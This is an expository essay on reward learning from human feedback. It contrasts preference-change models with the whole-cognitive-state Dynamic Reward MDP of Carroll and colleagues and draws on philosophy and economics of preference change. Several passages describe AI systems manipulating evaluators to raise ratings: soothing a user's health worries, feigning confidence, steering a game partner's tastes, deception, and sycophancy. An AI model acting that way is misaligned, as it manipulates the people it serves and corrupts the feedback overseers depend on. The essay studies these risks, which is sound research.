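# Preference change or cognitive-state change: two ways to model human feedback to AI systems

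## Learning from human judgements that change

Reward learning teaches an AI system what people want by estimating it from their judgements or behaviour. A developer shows people examples of what the system does, collects their ratings or choices, and fits a reward function to them. This function gives a number to each thing the system may do, and the developer then trains the system to make that number large. The people whose ratings, choices or reactions the system learns from are called evaluators. They do not always judge the same thing the same way twice, and there are two main ways to model this. In the preference-only model, only the evaluator's preferences change, so a shift in her judgements is a shift in what she wants. In the whole-state model, one variable stands for everything in the evaluator that can change, including her beliefs, emotions and bodily condition as well as her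 preferences. The choice of model determines what the system learns from a changed judgement and affects which parts of a person the system may try to change.

### From ratings to a trained system

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it back to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn a person's goals from their behaviour. They divide it into three steps:

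1. The developer collects feedback. The system produces answers, and people rate them or pick the better of two.
2. The developer fits a reward model. This is a second program, which takes in an answer and puts out a number, and the developer adjusts it until its numbers match the human judgements as closely as possible.
3. The developer optimises the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do. The system tries out answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from how the system answered before.

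In practice developers go round this loop several times.

The feedback usually contains little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes the common formats: a choice between two answers, a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from an ordinary user. Even when people rate answers on a finer scale, developers have often reduced the ratings to "A beat B" before training the reward model.

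In 2026 paid workers still help to improve Anthropic's language model, Claude, by selecting the answers they prefer, according to the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). Human feedback is one of three methods that Lambert (2026) lists in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* for refining a language model after its initial training. The other two are imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. AI graders also do much of the scoring that people once did, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models.

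In the standard mathematics of RLHF, as Casper and colleagues write it, the human is one person with one reward function, and feedback is that function plus random noise. They acknowledge that this framework departs from reality in several ways, and they list some sources of the noise: boredom, fading attention, time pressure, and pay per item, which rewards people for cutting corners. One contractor who had trained models for several firms even admitted to either choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

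### The logistic choice model

To get from choices to numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. The usual one dates from work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about them, gives it in its standard form. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards that the evaluator's reward function gives to two answers. The chance that she picks A is then the logistic function of the difference between them:

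P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the difference is 0, she picks A half the time. She picks A 73% of the time at +1, 88% at +2, and 27% at −1. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these percentages. The learner can also use the formula in reverse. If someone picks A 73% of the time, the learner divides 73 by 27 and takes the natural logarithm to get a reward difference of about +1.

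Under this model, a person who never changes can still be quite inconsistent. Suppose the difference stays at +1. If she makes the same comparison twice, she will give the same answer only 61% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 for picking A twice, plus 0.27 × 0.27 for picking B twice). So a contradiction between her answers is not by itself evidence that anything about her changed.

In the study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people came back after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. A person with fixed rewards who picks A 80% of the time would also agree with herself 68% of the time, so the reversals don't have to mean that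 preferences changed. The sample is small, and the pairs surely varied in how close the two answers were, so I would not give much weight to the exact match.

### The same evaluator on Monday and Friday

Suppose an evaluator's judgements do change. She compares many pairs of chatbot answers, each with a long, detailed answer A and a short answer B. On Monday she picks A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of +1. On Friday she picks A 27% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of −1.

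If a learner pools equal numbers of comparisons from the two days, A wins 50% of them. The estimated reward difference is then 0, which implies that she is indifferent, although she had a preference on both days. A system that used the pooled estimate would have no reason to favour either kind of answer, and would give her the one she would have picked about half the time. A system that gave her long answers on Monday and short ones on Friday would give her the one she would have picked 73% of the time.

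Pooling does not even recover her average attitude, except by luck. If the difference on Monday had been +3, she would have picked A 95% of the time that day. The pooled share of A choices would be 61%, and the learner would infer a difference of 0.45, although the average of +3 and −1 is +1.

Pooling the comparisons loses the information in their dates. If she judges the same pair twice on Monday, her two choices match 61% of the time. If she judges it once on Monday and once on Friday, they match only 39% of the time. For a truly indifferent person, both figures would be 50%. A developer with enough dated comparisons can therefore tell that something changed.

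It is harder to tell what changed, because any of three things could have brought her down to 27%. She may care less about accuracy than she did on Monday, and so see less point in the detail. She may care just as much but no longer trust the long answers to be accurate. Or she may be tired at the end of the week and not want to read four paragraphs.

### One person changing, or two people disagreeing

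The same pooled 50% could come from two people who never change, one at +1 and the other at −1. Researchers who study labelling therefore measure both inter-annotator agreement, which is agreement between different people who label the same items, and intra-annotator agreement, which is one person's agreement with their own earlier labels. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures intra-annotator agreement by comparing each person's "before" and "after" labels for the same texts.

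Disagreement between people can be large and stable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot replies to mental-health prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum acceptable level, their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one would most like them to agree. The ratings leaned in consistent directions, and in interviews each psychiatrist explained them with a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the patient engaged. Disagreement like this could arise without any of the three changing their mind.

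People tend to agree with their own earlier judgements more than with other people's, but far from perfectly. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored ambiguous pictures and repeated the task five months later. The correlation between a person's old and new scores was 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people's scores. So some of the apparent disagreement between two people would also appear if one person did the task twice.

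It may also be that the evaluator had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. One person saw the same reply to "Hello", a routine greeting with an offer of help, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. This person's values about greetings are unlikely to have changed twice. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude, an answer that someone gives because the task demands one.

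Researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice at the time. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases can't show how common such swings are, since the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases from their own reading of the content, not from reasons the evaluators reported. Still, the Kanye West case suggests that scores can change without preferences changing, since a person may like balance and dislike evasion on both occasions but notice a different quality each time.

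Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies do not average out with enough data. In their second dataset, people scored how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half of the evaluators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They acknowledge that whether such filtering produces a better reward model is an open question.

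An evaluator whose judgements change between Monday and Friday can be treated as two people whose views are combined by some kind of vote, but the vote is of little use if the AI system helped cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, grant that combining one person's views over time is similar to combining different people's views, but point out that the system's own actions can influence how the person changes. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health, after which she is easy to please.

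### Actions that change the evaluator

The logistic model treats each comparison separately, so it cannot represent this kind of influence. The usual model for decisions with later consequences is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a rule for how likely each next state is given the present state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far and the action its next reply. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, so an action that scores badly now can still be best if it leads to states where later actions score well.

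In an ordinary MDP, the reward function represents the evaluator's standard and stays the same as the world changes. The woman rating chatbot answers breaks this assumption, because she gives the same long answer a different number on Friday. Carroll and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the reward function change, including through the system's own actions. They present their paper as one about changing preferences, but the variable in their mathematics covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. The paper therefore contains both models, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

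The two models lead the system to use Friday's ratings differently. A developer who uses the preference-only model will record that she now prefers short answers, and the system will keep its answers short. If she was only tired, short answers will no longer suit her by Monday morning. If she had stopped trusting the long answers, shortening them is also a mistake, because she still wants accurate detail. The useful response would be to give her grounds for trust, or to fix the errors that made her lose it. A developer who uses the whole-state model can allow for all of these possibilities, but still cannot determine from the ratings alone which one is true.

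The system can also influence her. If training rewards it for the ratings she will give next week, it could raise them by becoming more accurate, by sounding more confident so that she trusts it more than she should, by asking for ratings when she is rested, or by gradually teaching her to care about things it does well. The preference-only model has to treat each of these effects on her as either a change in what she wants or noise.

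## When a change of judgement is a change of preference

In everyday speech, someone who wanted an umbrella this morning and doesn't want one this afternoon has changed her preference. Philosophers and economists would usually ask why before they agreed. If the sky has cleared, she dislikes getting wet as much as before, and only her belief about the weather has changed. If she has come to enjoy walking in the rain, her preference has changed, and a worse forecast won't make her want the umbrella again.

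### Fundamental and derived preferences

A preference is a comparison. To prefer tea to coffee is to want tea more than coffee, and a person who wants both equally is indifferent. Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. Under this assumption, preferences often can't change one at a time. If this person comes to prefer juice to tea, at least one of the other two preferences has to change.

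Researchers have long disagreed about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a summary of choices, so that a person prefers tea to coffee if she never takes coffee when she could have had tea. On that view, a lasting change in what she chooses is by definition a change of preference, whatever caused it. *Preference Change*, a short book by Strohmaier and Messerli that surveys the philosophical work, instead treats a preference as a mental state that helps to cause the choice. Two people can then change their choices in the same way for different reasons, and it makes sense to ask whether a preference or something else changed.

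Expected utility theory gives a way to separate the reasons. Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose that leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 to her in any weather. Carrying it is worth 3 if it rains, because it keeps her dry, and −1 if it doesn't, because it is a nuisance. If p is the probability she gives to rain, the expected utility of carrying it is:

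3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

At a 50% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella scores 1, so she takes it. At 10% it scores −0.6, so she leaves it behind. She switches at 25%. Her preference between carrying and leaving the umbrella has reversed, but the values 3, −1 and 0 have not changed. Her preference for carrying it was derived, since it rested only on what she believed the umbrella would do for her. Her preference for being dry over being wet is fundamental, if she wants to be dry for its own sake.

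Now suppose the forecast stays at 50% but she stops minding the rain, so an umbrella in the rain is worth 0.5 to her instead of 3. Carrying it now scores −0.25, so she leaves it behind. An onlooker sees the same behaviour as when the forecast improved, but this time a fundamental preference has changed.

Some evidence suggests that people treat ends and means differently. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people often kept a goal but switched to another way of reaching it when circumstances changed.

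Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference of the person's, combined with her beliefs, justifies or underlies it. We can find one by asking her "why?" until she can only answer that she just likes one thing more than the other. A fundamental preference change occurs when such a preference changes, appears or disappears. The same preference can be fundamental in one person and derived in another. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another wants to do good because she wants to obey God. A preference can also be both at once. Someone may want democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it reduces corruption, and she would still want democracy if she found out that it doesn't.

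A change set off by new information need not be derived. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who reads in a letter that someone she loved has died, and who then loses her taste for social events. The news changed what she wants without justifying the change, since it wasn't about social events and gave her no reason to expect less from them. So if an evaluator's ratings shift after she reads bad news, a developer can't conclude that only her beliefs have shifted.

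The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preference is as free of belief as this distinction seems to require. He points out that people want wealth and good health in most circumstances, but not if having them would make others envious enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a preference that holds only in certain circumstances need not derive from another preference. They add that the chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, since a finite mind can't store an endless chain and circular reasoning justifies nothing. This is a fair argument that people have some fundamental preferences, but it doesn't show which ones are fundamental.

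### Stable tastes in changing circumstances

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that fundamental preferences, or tastes, do not change in any important way and hardly differ between people. When behaviour changes, they want economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, both of which they interpret very broadly.

Stigler and Becker's method depends on a distinction between what people buy and what they ultimately want. They call the latter commodities, which people produce using goods, time and skill. One example is music appreciation, which a listener produces from the hours she spends on music and the skill she has built up through earlier listening. Stigler and Becker call this skill consumption capital.

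Suppose that an evening at the opera gives a woman 1 unit of appreciation when she is a novice and 3 when she is an experienced listener. Each unit is always worth 2 to her, and an evening at the cinema is always worth 4. As a novice, she compares 2 with 4 and goes to the cinema. Some years later, she compares 6 with 4 and goes to the opera. She values a unit of appreciation as much as before, but each hour at the opera now gives her more of it.

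Heroin works the other way round in their account. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it reduces the user's capacity to produce more. The same dose then gives her less euphoria, and if she is unwilling to go without it, she takes more heroin. They explain advertising as a change in what people believe a product will do for them, whether or not the belief is true. In fashion, people keep wanting social distinction, but a particular style of jacket provides it only for a time.

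The opera example does not fit easily into the umbrella picture, in which either a belief or a fundamental preference changes. The novice may have known all along that experienced listeners love opera, but her ability to appreciate it changed. One can still call her new preference derived, but only if one counts her skill, or her knowledge of what she now gets from opera, among the circumstances.

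Critics can object that this method would fit any behaviour. If she stops going to the opera, an economist can say that her consumption capital has run down, or that opera no longer brings her distinction. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They make the same objection to their opponents, who they say use changes of taste as a "convenient crutch" whenever the analysis gets stuck. Stigler and Becker's particular models do make predictions. One is that a tax should reduce consumption by addicts only a little when the addiction is harmful, as with heroin, and a good deal more when it is beneficial, as with music. A failed prediction would count against the model behind it, but not much against the general thesis, since an economist could always build another model with a different commodity.

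Strohmaier and Messerli, following Bradley, reply that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. They also argue that heroin interferes with the normal working of the nervous system, so if preferences are mental states that the nervous system produces, it would be surprising if heavy use left all the fundamental ones unchanged. This seems a good reason to reject the claim that fundamental preferences never change. The argument is less helpful in the opera case, because all learning alters the brain, even when it changes only a belief, such as whether it is going to rain.

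### Changing which features matter

In *Where do preferences come from?*, the philosophers Dietrich and List (2010) model a person's preferences as depending on the properties of her options. Only some of these properties motivate her at any given time, and the set of those that do is her motivational state. Her preferences change when her motivational state changes, while her weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties, stays fixed.

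They illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person's weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. Suppose she has to choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet:

| Properties that motivate her | Her preference |
|---|---|
| Sweetness only | The sweet cake |
| Health only | The healthy cake |
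| Both | The healthy cake |
| Neither | Indifferent |

She can go from one row to another without learning anything about the cakes. In another of their examples, a person who used to care whether food tasted rich develops gallstones and afterwards cares only whether it is healthy.

Dietrich and List give three reasons why an economist in the tradition of Stigler and Becker can't always redescribe such a change as the arrival of new information. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a person can only come to believe in a possibility to which she had already given some probability, so the redescription leaves no room for outcomes she had never thought of. Learning also tends to rule possibilities out for good, whereas people switch back and forth between preferences as their situation changes. Finally, someone who merely expected to learn more would have no reason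 to restrict his own future choices, yet a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that, once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will motivate him and reverse his preference.

The objection that the framework can fit any behaviour applies here too, since one can always say that some other property has started to matter. Dietrich and List answer that their framework becomes testable when one adds a hypothesis about which properties can motivate people, or when they can do so. Suppose that at most three properties can motivate a person at once. Three yes-or-no properties allow only eight combinations, and the person must be indifferent between options with the same combination. Anyone who ranked nine options without ties would refute the hypothesis. Without such a hypothesis, the objection holds, much as it does against Stigler and Becker's general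 thesis.

It remains unclear whether a change in which properties motivate someone is a change in her fundamental preferences. In the original version of Dietrich and List's account it is, because her ranking of fully described options has changed. In their second version, she ranks the options as she perceives them, so her perception changes while her preferences stay the same. The two versions predict identical choices. Dietrich and List say that the choice between the versions depends partly on one's point of view, and that psychology may ultimately have to settle it.

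### Breakfast, berries, opera and parenthood

All these accounts allow that no fundamental preference changes when someone refuses a second breakfast or learns that a food is unsafe. They differ on whether one changes when someone acquires a taste for opera or becomes a parent.

A woman eats a plate of pancakes at eight o'clock and turns down another at nine. At eight she was choosing between one breakfast and none, and at nine between two breakfasts and one, so her refusal doesn't show that her preferences changed. If no breakfast is worth 0 to her, one is worth 5 and two are worth 4, she can accept the first plate and refuse the second with the same preferences throughout. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. In a passage that Stigler and Becker quote, the economist Alfred Marshall points out that this law assumes no time for the person's own tastes to change. Whether being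 hungry can itself change what someone wants is a separate question.

As in the umbrella example, learning that a food is unsafe can change someone's choice without changing her preferences. Suppose that eating some wild berries is worth 2 if they are harmless and −50 if they are poisonous. Someone who is sure they are harmless will eat them. If she comes to think there is a 10% chance that they are poisonous, the expected value of eating them falls to −3.2 and she won't. She likes the taste and dislikes being ill just as much as before. But suppose she had eaten the berries and been sick. She might still find them disgusting after an expert convinced her that they were a harmless kind and that something else had made her ill. She would then have her old belief but not her old preference, which suggests that the experience changed more than her beliefs.

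The accounts differ on what changes when a woman comes to love opera by going to it. Marshall thought that hearing good music strengthens a person's taste for it. Stigler and Becker think she has acquired a skill that serves a taste she always had. Dietrich and List could say that she has begun to be motivated by properties she used to ignore, such as the way a melody returns in a later act. Which account is more plausible depends partly on what she wanted at the start. If she went to her first operas hoping to learn to enjoy them, it is natural to see her as investing in a skill. If she went because her husband insisted, and had no wish to become an opera lover, it is harder to believe that she wanted music appreciation all along. Stigler and Becker could still say so, but in this case a new taste would explain everything the supposedly constant taste does, and more simply.

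Parenthood is a central example of what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. Such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and changes what she cares about most. To use expected utility to decide whether to have a child, she needs a number for how good it would be, which she can't work out in advance. It is also unclear whether the number should come from her current preferences or from the ones she would have as a parent.

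A defender of stable tastes can say that a new mother always valued love and has discovered how much of it a child brings. Strohmaier and Messerli are unconvinced, because they expect pregnancy to affect the parts of the nervous system that produce preferences, and they object that Stigler and Becker give no argument against this. They also describe a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which the arrival of a new option counts as its own kind of preference change. Parenthood seems to involve this too, since nobody has preferences about a particular child before that child exists. A mother's general wish for any children of hers to do well might explain some of her new preferences, but it probably wouldn't explain why she would now give up her career for this child. Fundamental change is more plausible for many parents, though perhaps not for someone who had wanted children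 for years and found parenthood much as she expected.

Slower changes over a lifetime can be just as hard to classify. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence, while older people increasingly put emotionally meaningful relationships first. That research explains these changes partly by a shift in people's sense of how much time they have left. If a woman of seventy sees more of her old friends because she thinks she has few years left, her preference is derived, and it could reverse if a doctor told her she was likely to live longer.

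### What there is to respect

When fundamental preferences do change, it is hard to say what would be best for the person. *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) addresses this problem. A mother who gave up a life of travel, for example, could be worse off by her earlier preferences but better off by her current ones. Comparing utilities does not settle the matter, because a utility scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every utility she has now could make her present life seem better than her old one without changing any choice she would make. In this respect, comparing her with her earlier self is like comparing her with another person. Carroll and colleagues similarly ask which of a person's preferences should have authority when AI systems influence that person.

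The question would make little sense if preferences had no authority. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, gives two reasons why economists need preferences. Preferences and expectations together determine what people choose. And in welfare economics, an arrangement is morally permissible only if it reflects a compromise between people's conflicting preferences.

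Modelling an evaluator by her preferences is attractive mainly because it separates what she wants, which there is reason to give her, from what she mistakenly believes, which can be corrected. Suppose she wants to eat some poisonous berries only because she thinks they are safe. A friend who stops her is helping her to get what she wants. If the berries are harmless and he takes them away because he thinks she ought to like pears, he is overriding her. Similarly, if an evaluator wants accurate answers but wrongly distrusts long ones, an AI developer can try to satisfy her wish for accuracy while correcting for her distrust.

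The developer gets this advantage only by keeping fundamental preferences separate from derived ones and not treating each new rating as a new statement of what the rater wants for its own sake. Fundamental preferences also tend to be a more stable target than ratings. The rater may change her mind about the umbrella twice in a day as the forecast changes, while her dislike of getting wet may last for years.

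## Modelling the evaluator's whole cognitive state

Suppose an evaluator likes long answers on Monday but rejects them on Friday. A developer who records this as a change of preference has already decided what caused it. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) lets the developer leave the cause open. Its variable θ (theta) represents the evaluator's cognitive state, which includes everything internal to her that affects how she evaluates the system's behaviour.

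### The parts of a Dynamic Reward MDP

A DR-MDP has five parts. Two of them, the set of external states S and the set of actions A, are the same as in an ordinary MDP. The other three allow for an evaluator who changes:

- Θ is the set of cognitive states the evaluator can be in, such as rested, tired or distrustful.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the transition rule. It gives the probability of the next external state and the next cognitive state together, given the present ones and the action.
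- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. Each gives a number to a step from one external state to the next.

Because one transition rule covers both s and θ, a reply can change the conversation and the evaluator at the same time. Her cognitive state can also affect the conversation. For example, she may ask for sources if she is distrustful. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP in which Θ has only one member.

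Each reward function can score an answer from any day, so the evaluator's rested standard from Monday also applies to Friday's answer, even though she is tired on Friday. Suppose that when she is rested a long answer is worth 1 and a short one 0, and that when she is tired the values are reversed. If the chatbot gives her a long answer on both days, the total is 2 by Monday's standard, 0 by Friday's, and 1 if each day's standard applies to that day's answer. The DR-MDP does not specify which total the system should maximise, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing.

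One of their examples uses Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot cook onion soup together. The person wants a high score, but she also likes some jobs more than others. Here θ is a number between 0 and 1, and she gets an extra reward of θ for each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate she delivers. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If θ starts at 0, she gets the extra reward only for plates. After one onion θ is 0.5, after three it is 0.875, and a plate then takes it back to about 0.44. The robot can't set θ directly, but it can influence it by standing in front of the plates. Since she also wants points, she will eventually start on the onions and come to enjoy them.

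Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the reward functions and the transition rule are known. They want to show that even someone who knows exactly how the evaluator might change would find it hard to say what the system should do.

### Why "cognitive state" and not "preferences"

Although Carroll and colleagues present their paper as one about changing preferences, they acknowledge in a footnote that the model is more general, and in an appendix they explain why they prefer the broader term. The lead author, Carroll, also describes his research interests as changes in people's preferences, values and beliefs. The argument for the broader term goes like this:

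1. People's judgements of an AI system depend on their beliefs, moods and biases as well as on their preferences.
2. Current reward learning techniques do not separate these influences.
3. So the reward function that such a technique learns belongs to the person's whole cognitive state at the time, and not to her preferences alone.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the first premise with familiar examples. People click on clickbait, eat doughnuts they had said they wouldn't want, and like chatbots that flatter them. Beginners at chess make moves that lose the game. A learner that took these choices at face value would infer that people want clickbait, doughnuts and flattery, and that beginners want to lose at chess.

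The logistic choice model treats human feedback as a mostly accurate indication of what people want, because it assumes that they know what they are choosing between and that their errors are random. But a beginner makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so an AI system using this model treats them as evidence of what she wants.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar problem with foresight. Someone choosing between two cars may consider how well each will age. A learner that sees only the choice can't tell how much of it reflects what the person wants for its own sake and how much reflects what they expect to follow, and common techniques can reward a means as if it were an end.

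More data would not solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward function that a learner would get from unlimited data and a perfect fit, and traces any systematic bias in it to the feedback itself. Testing may not reveal the bias either. Developers usually check how well a reward model predicts held-out human judgements, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check misses any bias shared by the training and held-out judgements. If raters were under sustained strain when they made both sets, a reward model that had learned the effects of strain would still pass. It is still a hypothesis that strain affects ratings in this way, and the size of any effect is unknown.

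The second premise has exceptions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reviews methods from neighbouring fields that try to infer a person's beliefs about how the world works separately from her goals. Other researchers add a rationality parameter, β, to the logistic formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

At a reward difference of +1, she picks the better answer 95% of the time if β is 3, 73% if it is 1, and 50% if it is 0. A developer can set β lower for less expert raters or less reliable kinds of feedback. But as long as β is positive, she picks the better answer more than half the time, so β can't represent a bias that consistently favours the worse one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that earlier methods of this kind set β for a whole situation, and so also give less weight to feedback from people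 in it who avoided the bias. The second premise is therefore true of standard RLHF, but not of all research on reward learning.

One could accept both premises and still use the word "preference" by saying that someone who has just eaten has an instantaneous preference against food. Carroll and colleagues find this more misleading than talking about cognitive states, which lets people draw their own boundaries between preferences, values, beliefs and feelings. Using "preference" this way would also blur the distinction between what an evaluator wants and what she mistakenly believes.

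This conclusion needs a qualification, because most datasets combine judgements from many people in many cognitive states, and a reward function learned from them may not match any state that anyone was ever in. Carroll and colleagues say that it would almost certainly be a mixture, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what kind. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the feedback but isn't among the reward model's inputs. In one of their examples, a preference depends on the day of the week but the model ignores the date. They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

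Suppose the evaluator compares a long answer, a short answer and a one-line answer, that every pair comes up equally often, and that she is rested for 60% of her comparisons:

| | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Rested (60%) | Long, short, one-line |
| Tired (40%) | Short, one-line, long |

The evaluator picks the long answer over the short one 60% of the time. She also picks the long answer over the one-line answer 60% of the time, but she always picks the short answer over the one-line answer. The long answer therefore wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and the short answer wins 70%, so the learned reward function ranks the short answer first. If the developer had left the one-line answer out of the dataset, the long answer would have ranked first. The ranking reflects the developer's choice of answers as well as the evaluator's cognitive states.

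### A reward function defined by the technique that learns it

Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ, a person's reward function in cognitive state θ, as whatever the best available reward learning technique returns when used to learn how that person would currently evaluate any step. If a developer used the technique on the same person twice, 80 years apart, it would almost certainly return two different functions, so by this definition the person's reward function would have changed.

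What counts as a reward change then depends on the technique. Suppose on Friday the evaluator still wants accurate answers but no longer trusts long ones to be accurate. A technique that uses only her choices will return a new reward function. A technique that also uses her estimates of each answer's accuracy could return the same function for both days and attribute the difference to her beliefs. So if someone invented the second technique next year, this year's reward change would no longer count as one, although the facts about the evaluator would be the same.

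The definition also counts the technique's mistakes as facts about the person. As long as the best technique misreads a beginner's blunders, her reward function favours losing at chess. This would be absurd as an account of what she wants, and R_θ makes more sense as a measurement. For predicting what an AI system will learn to do, the measurement is what matters, because the system trains on it.

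Carroll and colleagues use "cognitive state" and "reward parameterization" (their name for whatever picks out one reward function) interchangeably. This creates another difficulty, because different cognitive states can produce the same evaluations. A tired evaluator and a distrustful one might both rate the short answer 1 higher than the long one, but only the tired one is likely to have recovered by Monday. If θ contained only their current evaluations, the transition rule would have to treat them alike, and would predict Monday's ratings badly for at least one of them. For the rule to predict both evaluators' ratings well, θ has to contain more than a technique can infer from the current ratings.

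Although Carroll and colleagues chose such a broad variable, they don't regard every change in it as a real change in what the person wants. They think that changes of belief, satiation and visceral factors (passing bodily or emotional conditions such as hunger, pain or fear) should generally not count as reward changes. It seems strange to them to say that someone's reward function has changed when she has only learned something about the world, and they call it debatable whether it changes when someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another.

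They include these factors in θ as a fallback, because current techniques can't keep them out. To stop a change of belief from counting as a reward change, a developer would have to remove the influence of beliefs from the learned reward function, which they expect to be very hard. They call the result "slightly unsatisfying" and identify distinguishing reward changes from belief updates as a gap in the literature.

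Even if a technique did separate beliefs, the developer would still have to make a value judgement about whether to score the system by the evaluator's actual beliefs or by the judgements she would make if her beliefs were correct. If her actual beliefs are the standard, the system might be able to raise its score by deceiving her.

### Whether the category is too wide

An obvious objection to the whole-state model is that it explains nothing, because it can fit any record of ratings. Whatever the ratings are, some DR-MDP will fit them, since one can always give the evaluator a new cognitive state (θ) for each rating. Stigler and Becker complained that economists used changes of taste in this way, and a change of cognitive state is even easier to invoke.

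This is true of the bare model, which rules nothing out until someone specifies the cognitive states and the transition rule. The Overcooked example specifies both. In it, a player who has just put an onion in a pot must have a θ of at least 0.5, so that version of the model would be wrong if such players still clearly preferred plates.

The breadth is useful instead for proving results that hold whatever the variable contains. The hidden context of Siththaranjan and colleagues is wider still than θ, since it can include who the evaluator is, what instructions she had, and random error in her judgement. Their result about Borda count applies to all of these. They also developed a method that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the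 data did not show which criterion each rater had used. The method detected that context was missing, and its scores were highly uncertain where the two aims conflicted.

A developer can use a warning like that without knowing what the hidden factor is. The method can also become more cautious about answers that score well on average but badly under some conditions. In their experiments, this made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. But this caution doesn't help a developer decide whether the evaluator needs better evidence or rest.

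### The search for a "true reward function"

Modelling reward functions that moods and biases have distorted may seem perverse. A person may have a "true reward function", which represents what she would want from the system if she took all her past, present and possible future selves into account. If so, developers should presumably try to learn that instead, and most of the apparent changes in her reward function might then disappear.

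Carroll and colleagues doubt that a true reward function exists, because it would require a single correct way to weigh the views of a person's different selves against each other. Their main reply is that even if one exists, a developer could learn it only by correcting the person's flawed feedback or by getting flawless feedback from them, and they consider neither realistic.

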